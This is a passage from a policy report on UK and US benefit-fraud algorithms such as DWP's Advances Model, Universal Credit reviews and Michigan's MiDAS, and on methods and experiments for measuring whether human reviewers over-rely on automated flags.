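The figure of 49 comes from a very small group, 0.1% of the data, most of whom would not normally qualify for Universal Credit at that age. The result for couples is more troubling, although DWP calls it "good". DWP treats the two measures as consistent if they point in the same direction, however far apart they are. If 20% of single claimants' referrals are correct, only about 5% of couples' are. Couples are nearly as likely as single people to face a check, and almost all their checks would then be needless. The same test would pass a model that was useless for couples, as long as it referred them slightly less often.

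DWP concludes that there is minimal concern of discrimination and that it is reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it. It points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group may partly reflect people pretending to belong to it. Staff decide every referred request, and the median delay for those they approve is one day. These are fair points about the typical claimant, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest approvals took, and it excludes honest claimants whom staff refused.

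The Public Law Project, a legal charity, says the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The 2025 figures support the concern about age and show that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. They do not establish that it discriminated against disabled people. The model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others, but a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law. DWP measured only one legally protected characteristic, age, because fewer than 70% of the referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It could have surveyed a random sample of those claimants instead.

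### Silent running and pilots

If the test results are acceptable, the agency connects the model to live claims but hides its output from the people who decide them. After a few weeks, staff check a random sample of the claims the model would have flagged and another of those it would have passed. This silent run exposes practical faults, such as a data feed that arrives a day late or a question that most claimants leave blank.

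Testing can also expose a system that does not work. One DWP matching tool, in use from 2020 to 2024, got only 35% of its matches right, and agents had to correct the rest. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* attributes this to an algorithm that compared spellings and ignored context. Checking a hundred matches before launch would have been enough to reveal the problem.

A silent run cannot show what happens when officials act on the flags, so the agency also needs a pilot. It should assign claims at random to the model or the existing method during the same months, because a comparison with last year would mix the model's effect with the effects of everything else that has changed. The pilot must use the staff, forms and checks that the agency will use afterwards, which HMRC's pilot did not do. Until it has the results, the agency should avoid consequences that are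 hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment.

### The 2026 trial for Universal Credit reviews

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews check whether people on Universal Credit are being paid too much or too little, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP reviewed around 25,000 claims in 2022, the first year, and has since reviewed more than a million. It eventually aims to review around 8 million, according to CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review*.

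In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select Universal Credit claims for review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By 2026 it was testing a machine-learning model for that purpose. The department says that the model only helps to choose cases and that staff will make every decision (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). It also says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure is for the reviews as a whole and is not evidence of how well the model works.

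The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, objects that earlier DWP tools flagged some groups disproportionately and that past data could pass this bias on to the new model. It says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so many people go through an intrusive and stressful process unnecessarily. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the figure at 20% for 2024/25, below the 24% DWP had expected.

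If 20% of reviews find a wrong claim, a million reviews would include about 800,000 of correct claims. The burden on the people reviewed is less certain, because the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, draws on 22 interviews. The low hit rate is also the best reason to try a model. If better selection raised the rate to 30%, DWP could find as many wrong claims with a third fewer reviews.

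The trial can establish whether the model does this if DWP compares it with the present method on claims from the same period. With about 1,100 reviews for each method, DWP would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, and it completes far more reviews than that. Comparing small groups of claimants would take larger samples. DWP should also report underpayments separately, because claimants benefit when the model finds that DWP owes them money.

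Critics also want claimants to know why DWP selected them. DWP replies that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the criteria, but not the error rates, since knowing what share of flags were correct would not help a fraudster. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows that DWP gave none of these figures and instead said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, because the Advances Model sends requests to staff who approve or decline a payment, and the new model selects claims for review.

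Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary, has said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. That promise is worth much more if DWP publishes the figure it expects before it sees the results.

### Checks on a system in service

Once the system is live, reviewers see only the claims it flags, so the agency also has to check some unflagged claims for missed errors. In the illustration, 400 of the 93,500 unflagged claims are wrong, so staff who check 1,000 of them at random will find about four errors. That result would be consistent with anywhere from about 100 to 950 missed errors in total, and therefore with a sensitivity between 63% and 94%. Checking 5,000 narrows the sensitivity range to roughly 73% to 87%. An agency that cannot check that many can check a larger share of the claims just below the threshold, where errors are more likely, and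 weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Each week, staff should also compare live claims with those in the test. If 12% of claimants in the test data were self-employed and 20% are now, the test results may no longer apply. The same is true if blank answers suddenly rise. These comparisons take little work and give early warning, but they miss changes that leave the inputs looking the same. For example, fraudsters who learn to copy honest applications will not change the averages, and only checks of outcomes will reveal them.

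The agency should write its stopping rule before launch. In the illustration, it expects a precision of 25%. It could decide to suspend the system if 80 or fewer of the first 400 flags are correct. If the true precision is 25%, this rule has about a 1% chance of stopping the system needlessly. If the true precision is 15%, the rule will almost certainly stop it. Without a rule set in advance, managers who have seen the figures can easily find a reason to wait another month, especially if they have already announced the savings.

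The rule must also specify who will switch the system off and what will happen to claims already flagged. According to its record, DWP retrains the Advances Model after "a significant reduction in performance", but the record does not define "significant". DWP does have a numerical rule for disparities, which calls a relative likelihood "notable" when it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. Several groups were outside that range in 2024/25, but the rule led only to retraining and the model stayed in use. In October 2026 the National Audit Office, in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, praised the department for testing ideas before wider use but asked it to give staff clearer guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

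### Michigan's MiDAS and the limits of appeals

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. It flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time.

The cases re-examined in 2016 were the more than 20,000 decided by computer alone, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If 93% of 20,000 were wrong, that is 18,600 false findings of fraud, or at least 35% of all the flags. The agency decided cases this way for 22 months, but an official who had checked 20 of the computer's decisions by hand in the first month would probably have found 18 or 19 of them wrong.

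The 93% does not apply to about 28,000 further cases that the computer identified but staff had some part in. The agency began reviewing these separately in 2017. A lower error rate among them would not by itself prove that staff had caught the computer's mistakes. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that these cases also included contact with the claimant, whose answers may explain a lower rate. The cases that reached staff may also have been different to begin with. To measure the effect of human involvement, the agency would have had to send flagged cases to staff at random.

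Appeals did not expose the scale of the problem in time. The state was slow to reopen old cases, and Michigan Public (2016) reports that the governor's office believed state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor did not think the bar applied where the state had failed to follow federal rules. He also said the state agency's notices still fell short of federal law. Someone who never receives a proper notice may first learn of the accusation when the state takes her tax refund, when the year may already be over.

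Even with good notices, appeals undercount errors. Some people lack the time, documents or confidence to appeal, and others assume that the computer must be right. The agency can estimate the undercount by reopening a random sample of decisions. Suppose it has refused 1,000 claims and appeals have overturned 25. Staff reopen 200 of the refusals at random and find 30 wrong, which suggests about 150 wrong refusals among the 1,000. Appeals would have corrected only one in six of them. A later fall in appeals might mean that the system had improved, or that a new letter had made appealing harder.

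Analysts can learn from successful appeals only if they know which cases the system flagged and which version was running. DWP can give each case a marker that only analysts can see, which would let them link appeals to referrals without showing reviewers which requests the Advances Model referred.

### Returning errors to their source

When staff confirm an error, they should record what was wrong and report it to the person who can correct the cause. They report a wrong wage figure to whoever manages the employer data, and a misunderstood question to the team that designs the form. If the data were right but the flag was wrong, they send the case to the model's owner. Whoever receives the report looks for other claims with the same fault, fixes them, and reports back by a set date. Staff also correct the case's label so that the next version of the model is not trained on the mistake.

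A correction has to reach every system that used the wrong result. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a woman says that the agency cleared her of fraud but still took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards an old debt. If her account is right, the agency changed its finding without stopping the debt collection.

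Officials must also confirm that promised repairs have been made. Michigan announced that from August 2015 only trained staff would decide fraud cases, but in May 2016 a lawyer for claimants said that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate". Records of who opened each file, and for how long, could have settled the dispute. A retrained model may correct the old errors and introduce new ones, so the agency should also test it on later claims and run it without acting on its results before it replaces the old version.

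## Measuring how far reviewers rely on the system

An agency can't tell from its model's precision whether reviewers correct the model's mistaken flags. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to answer them.

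### Agreement and precision

Suppose a reviewer accepts 380 of 400 flags, or 95%. If precision is 25%, only 100 of the 400 flags are right, so at least 280 of the flags she accepted are wrong.

If precision is 97%, 388 flags are right and 12 are wrong, and the same agreement rate may be sound. The reviewer's 20 overrides could include all 12 wrong flags, which would protect every honest claimant who was flagged. They could also include none of them, in which case she has corrected no errors and paid 20 fraudulent claims.

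*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on a normal acceptance rate. It lists several signs of excessive reliance, including accepting outputs more often than the system is correct. An office that knows its system's precision can check for this quickly. The check identifies a reviewer who accepts 95% of flags when only 25% are correct, but it can't distinguish a good reviewer from a useless one when 97% are correct.

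### Wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected

To tell those two reviewers apart, the office has to find out which outputs were wrong and calculate two shares:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

At 25% precision, the reviewer's over-reliance rate is at least 280 ÷ 300, or 93%. At 97% precision, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The agency that wanted its reviewers to clear at least 95% of wrong flags and refuse at least 80% of fraudulent requests was setting a maximum over-reliance rate of 5% and a maximum under-reliance rate of 20%.

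The office should report both rates, because a single combined score can rise even when reviewers get no better at catching the system's errors. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a system's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

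Omission errors need a third figure:

omission rate = visible problems that reviewers missed in unflagged cases ÷ all visible problems in unflagged cases that they handled

A problem is visible if the reviewer could have found it with the information she had. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible to the person overseeing a system from whether she can detect them. If a social worker overlooks a note about an injury, the office may need to change her training or workload, but if nobody wrote the note, the office needs to change how it gathers information.

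All three figures depend on each case having a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that text from generative AI often has no single correct version. An office can still test whether reviewers check particular facts. For example, it could remove the sentence about a disability from the summary of a case file and count how many reviewers open the file and notice.

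### When the reviewer judges first

A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag may have deferred to the system or made the same mistake on her own. To tell which, the office can record her judgement before she sees the output and again afterwards. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this.

Only the cases where her first judgement differs from the output are informative. If they agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain. Two shares then describe what she does when they differ:

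harmful switching = correct first judgements abandoned for wrong output ÷ all correct first judgements followed by wrong output

helpful switching = wrong first judgements corrected by right output ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by right output

Researchers usually report how often people who were wrong at first switch to the system's advice when it is correct, which they call "relative AI reliance". They also report how often people keep a correct judgement when the system's advice is wrong, which they call "relative self-reliance". Ideally both would be 100%.

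In this illustration, two reviewers each judge 200 files with known answers, and each disagrees with the output on 100 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgements followed by wrong output | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, abandoned | 15 (25%) | 40 (67%) |
| Wrong first judgements followed by right output | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, corrected | 30 (75%) | 5 (13%) |
| Net change in correct decisions | +15 | −35 |

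Each reviewer switched to the system's answer in 45 of the 100 disagreements. Both therefore have a switch rate of 45%, a measure some studies report, even though the system helped Reviewer A and badly misled Reviewer B.

Anyone comparing published figures should check what the researchers divided by. Reviewer A's 15 harmful switches are 25% of her chances to make one, 15% of all her disagreements with the system, and 7.5% of all 200 files. Raees and Papangelis give all disagreements as the denominator for over-reliance.

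Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the last kind of denominator. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of all the aided estimates, an expert replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. That total includes cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. However, every expert had the AI's help the second time, so some of these changes might have happened without it.

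When the judgement is an amount, the office can measure how far the reviewer moves:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (system's figure − first figure)

If a reviewer first puts an overpayment at £1,000, sees the system's figure of £2,000 and settles on £1,500, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the output, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula doesn't work when her first figure matches the system's. The result also doesn't depend on which figure was right.

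### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to override

A reviewer may catch more wrong flags by getting better at recognising them or by overriding more flags overall, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a way to think about overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

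The signal here is a wrong flag. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the two quantities in much the same setting. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the overseer distinguishes flawed recommendations from sound ones. The second, the criterion c, measures how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects one:

d′ = Z(share of wrong flags overridden) − Z(share of right flags overridden)

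c = −½ × [Z(share of wrong flags overridden) + Z(share of right flags overridden)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher d′ means the reviewer has more skill, and a lower c means she overrides more readily. The following figures are invented.

| | Cautious reviewer | Suspicious reviewer | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
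| Wrong flags overridden | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Right flags overridden | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| c | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Correct decisions at 25% precision | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Correct decisions at 97% precision | 79% | 61% | 80% |

At 25% precision, the suspicious reviewer makes more correct decisions than the cautious one, although she is no better at telling wrong flags from right ones. When nearly all the flags are right, her suspicion does more harm than good. An office that tells its staff to challenge the system more may therefore make cautious reviewers suspicious and mistake this for an improvement. If staff cannot check the data against anything else, d′ for errors in that data will be close to zero, however much the office encourages them to challenge the system.

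Some deference to a useful system is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person aided by an alert system should require less evidence to act when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the loss from misplaced reliance by comparing people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It distinguishes two losses, one from following advice too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell cases apart. The office can reduce the first by telling reviewers how often the flags are right, but reducing the second requires better information or more skill.

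The formula for d′ fails when a share is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens in small tests. A standard correction, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces 0% with 0.5 ÷ n and 100% with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials. A reviewer who catches all 20 wrong flags would count as having caught 97.5% of them.

### Override logs and blind second reviews

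The easiest evidence to collect is a log of what reviewers did. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations in *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, to record when a reviewer challenges or overrides an automated decision and what they considered. If the log also records the system version and the time spent on each file, it can show that overrides halved after an update or that one reviewer accepts every flag in 20 seconds. But it does not show which decisions were right, and it may not count an override when a reviewer telephones the claimant and corrects the earnings figure so that the flag disappears.

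Logging also changes how people work. If an override requires a written explanation and an acceptance takes one click, tired staff will accept. If managers praise overrides, staff may override a few decisions to look independent. In Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides, the logs would have been full of agreement, whatever the advisers thought. An office can reduce these distortions by asking for a short reason for acceptances as well as overrides, and by keeping override counts out of appraisals.

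A blind second review provides evidence of whether the first decision was correct, which the log does not. Another official decides the case from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the first decision. The EDPS notes that working separately reduces bias from the first judgement.

For the reviewer who accepted 380 flags at 25% precision, the office draws 100 of the accepted flags at random. The second official finds 74 of them wrong, which suggests that about 281 of the 380 are wrong. She also checks all 20 overrides and agrees with 19. The over-reliance rate is about 281 ÷ (281 + 19), or 94%.

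The second official can also be wrong. As in an audit of labels, she needs evidence from outside the file, and a third person should settle disagreements. Reviewers may also take less care if they think a colleague will catch their mistakes. This is less likely if the office checks only a small share of cases and draws the sample after the reviewers have decided.

### First judgements and planted cases

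Recording first judgements shows how the output changed a decision, but it can also change how reviewers work. A reviewer who has recorded an answer may defend it, in which case the office will measure less over-reliance than occurs in ordinary work. Or she may enter an answer without much thought, knowing that she can revise it in a moment. The office also has to mix in unflagged cases, because a reviewer who receives only flagged ones already knows the output. DWP already has first judgements from its staff, who decide on advances without seeing the score, but it has no second judgements to compare them with because staff never see the score afterwards.

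Another way to measure reliance is to give the same file to different reviewers and show the system's output only to some, chosen at random. Suppose 20% of reviewers who do not see the output refuse an honest claimant, compared with 45% of those who see a wrong flag. The flag then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the refusals, and the other 20 are mistakes reviewers make anyway. The same comparison works for omission errors if the output is a false "low risk".

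Measuring how far reviewers rely on the system requires files with known answers, as does testing them with planted cases. The EDPS describes a similar method in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. It also trains screeners by giving them immediate feedback. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether a reviewer's input is meaningful.

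Planted cases are the most direct way to measure over-reliance, because the office knows the right answer before the reviewer starts. But they show only whether reviewers catch the errors that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers also cannot phone an invented claimant unless a colleague plays her part, and without those calls the test covers only errors that the documents reveal. Reviewers may recognise a planted file by its tidy paperwork and warn one another.

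Planting errors also makes errors more common. In an office where 12 of 400 flags are wrong, planting another 20 raises the share of wrong flags from 3% to nearly 8%. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so reviewers may be more alert during the test than usual. The office would then overestimate how many real errors they catch. Comparing the results with a blind review of real cases would show the size of the overestimate.

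### Twelve errors out of twenty

Suppose an office plants 20 wrong flags and a reviewer catches 12. Her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The whole interval is far below a 95% target, so the office can conclude that she falls short of it, but can't tell whether she catches half of all errors or three quarters of them.

Her result is also too imprecise to rank her against colleagues. If another reviewer catches 15 of 20, the difference could easily be luck, and a manager who rewarded one and disciplined the other would mostly be responding to chance. If 120 of 200 are caught, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. An office can reach 200 by giving 20 cases to each of ten reviewers, but the result then describes the office, not any one reviewer. The true uncertainty will also be somewhat larger if the reviewers differ a lot or all receive the same 20 files.

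### A minimum plan for one office

This plan suits an office that reviews about 6,000 flags a year. The 200 planted cases add roughly 3% to its workload, and the blind reviews add about another 3%.

| What the office does | Cases a year | Figure it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plants wrong flags | 100 | Share accepted |
| Plants right flags | 50 | Share rejected |
| Plants unflagged cases with a visible problem | 50 | Share missed |
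| Has a second official decide real flagged cases blind | 200 | Over-reliance and under-reliance in real work |
| Logs every output, decision, reason and system version | All | Override rate by month and version |

With these numbers, the office can detect a serious failure but not a small change. If reviewers reject 10 of the 50 right flags, for example, the true share of right flags they reject could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The blind reviews should include both accepted and overridden flags, as in the earlier example. The third row applies only where reviewers handle unflagged cases, as social workers do. If unflagged claims go straight to payment, the office relies on random checks of those claims instead.

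To compare groups, the office can write its planted cases in pairs that differ only in one detail, such as the claimant's nationality, and give the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong flags against UK nationals and 60% of those against others, the office would need about 80 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 100 wrong flags a year, this would take more than a year and a half, so the office should choose the comparison that worries it most and combine the results over time. The blind reviews should also cover enough people from each group, because invented pairs cannot reproduce every difference between real claimants.

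The office should repeat the measurements after each new version of the system. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in one-off encounters, and little is known about how it develops with use. Results from a reviewer's first month may not predict how much she relies on the system in her second year.

### Keeping planted cases away from real people

Staff should create planted cases by inventing a person or thoroughly disguising a closed case, and must never add a false fact to a real claimant's file. They should use reference numbers that the agency never issues. Each file also carries a hidden marker, which makes the software block payments, letters and data-sharing and keep the file out of official statistics and the model's training data. Before the first test, staff should run a few planted cases through the whole process to confirm that the blocks work. Afterwards,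 they should account for every planted case each day.

Someone with access to the list of planted cases has to be on call whenever those cases are in circulation. A social worker who believes an invented child is in danger may phone the police or leave to visit the home, and the person on call must be able to stop her at once. In child protection, it may be safer to run the test in a separate session, even though reviewers will then know it is a test.

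Planted cases can also harm real claimants by making them wait while a reviewer works on an invented file. The office should schedule extra staff time and pause the test when urgent cases build up. It should tell reviewers that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Reviewers who fear punishment may start overriding every flag that looks slightly odd, including correct ones.

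## Controlled experiments on reviewers' reliance

An agency can add planted cases to its live work only once the system is running. Before launch, it can run an experiment by randomly varying one thing in files with known answers and comparing reviewers' decisions. It can also learn from published experiments, although their results seem to contradict one another. In some, people follow wrong advice, and in others they ignore advice that would have earned them money. Part of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

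### Designing a test before launch

Suppose an agency wants to know whether fraud flags will lead its reviewers to refuse honest claimants. It takes files from honest claimants and shows each reviewer one of three versions, chosen at random. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the reviewer sees with the file | Honest claimants refused |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20% |
| A wrong flag, attributed to an experienced colleague | 35% |
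| The same wrong flag, attributed to software | 36% |

The wrong flag raises refusals by 15 percentage points when attributed to a colleague and by 16 when attributed to software. Comparing only the last two rows correctly shows that reviewers trust software about as much as a colleague, but it does not reveal that the software would cause 16 extra refusals for every 100 honest claimants it flagged. An agency deciding whether to launch also needs results from a group without advice, which some published experiments leave out.

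An experiment also needs far fewer people to measure the effect of the advice than the effect of the label. With about 120 decisions in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 36%. It would need almost 1,500 decisions in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 40%. Both group sizes go up if the same reviewers decide several files.

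The agency must then choose how to make the advice wrong. If the file contains an employer's letter that contradicts the flag, the test shows whether reviewers give the letter due weight. If nothing in the file contradicts the flag, the test is useful only if reviewers can look for evidence elsewhere.

An experiment's task should follow the same order as the real work. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments that simulate RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The researchers suspected that this order encourages agreement, so they varied when participants saw the assessment.

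Incentives can also distort the results. Participants who earn money for right answers may take more care than officials whose managers count completed files. Green proposes starting with lay participants, but experiments in the Netherlands show that their behaviour can be a poor guide to what officials will do.

### Three Dutch studies of a score and a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and the others that consultants had. They described the scores to everyone as 95%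 accurate.

The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. The most negative written evaluation always went to one of the two higher scorers, so participants had to decide whether to believe the scores or the evaluations. The researchers counted how many participants dropped the teacher with the lowest score.

The first two studies, in February and March 2020, used Dutch citizens, who can serve on real school boards. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from national and local government. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scored teacher had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for half the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the other half.

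| Share who dropped the lowest-scored teacher | Study 1: 605 citizens | Study 2: 904 citizens | Study 3: 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher had a Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher had a Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

(The comparisons by name include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.)

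Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the experts. In the two studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the experts. Given the sample sizes, the true figure for the algorithm could plausibly be from about 8% to 15%, which rules out a large difference. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, which they define in this study as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both. Their experiment does not measure over-reliance as an agency would need to, because every group saw a score and the task had no correct answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, the roughly 80% of participants who followed the written evaluation instead may have relied too little on the score.

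The score may also have influenced fewer people than the table suggests. About 8% of citizens dropped the teacher whom neither source had rated worst, so some of the 11% who dropped the lowest-scored teacher were probably careless or had reasons of their own. Among civil servants who saw an algorithmic score, more dropped this teacher whom neither source had rated worst (6.0%) than the one with the lowest score (4.8%).

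The researchers describe the result for the Moroccan name as selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The evidence for it is thin. Among the citizens, 47 people dropped the lowest-scored teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 35 when she had a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which rules out the opposite effect in advance. The researchers had registered their prediction beforehand, which justified using that test, but in the third study the name had the opposite effect.

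It's also unclear whether the bias applies to advice from software. When the score came from experts, 12.9% of citizens followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. When it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between these gaps and concluded that the bias occurs with both kinds of advice. They may be right, but most of the observed effect came from advice attributed to experts.

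The civil servants took part just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and staff who checked the flagged claims accused many innocent families of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a few weeks before the third study began.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider why the civil servants did not share the citizens' bias. Professional training might have protected them, although other research finds discrimination among trained officials too. They might also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since a panel with links to the government had invited them. The researchers find it most plausible that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

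They could not test this, because every civil servant answered after the scandal. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked about governments' use of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the idea that the scandal had reduced trust in algorithms, but the group is too small to prove it. Lower trust also doesn't explain why civil servants were more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

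An agency that relied on the 2020 test on citizens would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own officials in 2021. If the scandal was the reason for the difference, the 2021 result may not hold for officials hired since.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

Earlier American experiments pointed to a similar bias. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, Green and Chen showed laypeople the details of arrests and asked them to predict who would reoffend, with or without a risk score from an algorithm. Participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Two defendants with the same score could therefore be treated differently. But in a similar task, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that a score did not significantly change people's decisions, even when participants learned how accurate it was or earned money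 for correct predictions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in a setting closer to a workplace, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. It recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a task for the experiment. "Job applicants" had added numbers for five minutes, and "borrowers" had received money and decided how much to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

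About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have made little difference. Professionals followed the discriminatory system about as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, and picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap in grades was fairly wide. Professionals earned no more with a system than without one, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice),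 not automation bias.

Yet this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without a system, the professionals favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. They showed no gender preference with the fair system and favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. An agency that saw 55% agreement in its logs might conclude that its reviewers were thinking for themselves and miss the harm. To detect it, the agency has to compare outcomes for each group with and without the system.

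The researchers also argue that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, but their data support only part of this. People who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant did choose more of them, but by about the same margin whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system. So the systems neither restrained these preferences nor gave people an excuse to indulge them, which differs from the selective adherence Green and Chen observed.

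Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that warning reviewers that a system discriminates might not be enough, because they also need to know what their employer wants them to do about it. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

### Letting people adjust a prediction

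The professionals could have spotted the generic system's bias, because the screen showed the grade it gave each applicant for gender and nationality. In many offices, though, a reviewer sees a prediction and cannot tell whether it is wrong. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what people do in that situation. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each of 20 students, such as family background and favourite subject, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

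Participants chose whether to take recommendations from an algorithm or another person. The researchers selected recommendations that were almost identical and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time even when they could change nothing, and the figure was seven percentage points higher among those who could make adjustments. Letting staff override a system may therefore help an agency persuade them to use it.

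The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed the worst ones less often than the others (60% against 64%) and made smaller changes to them (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

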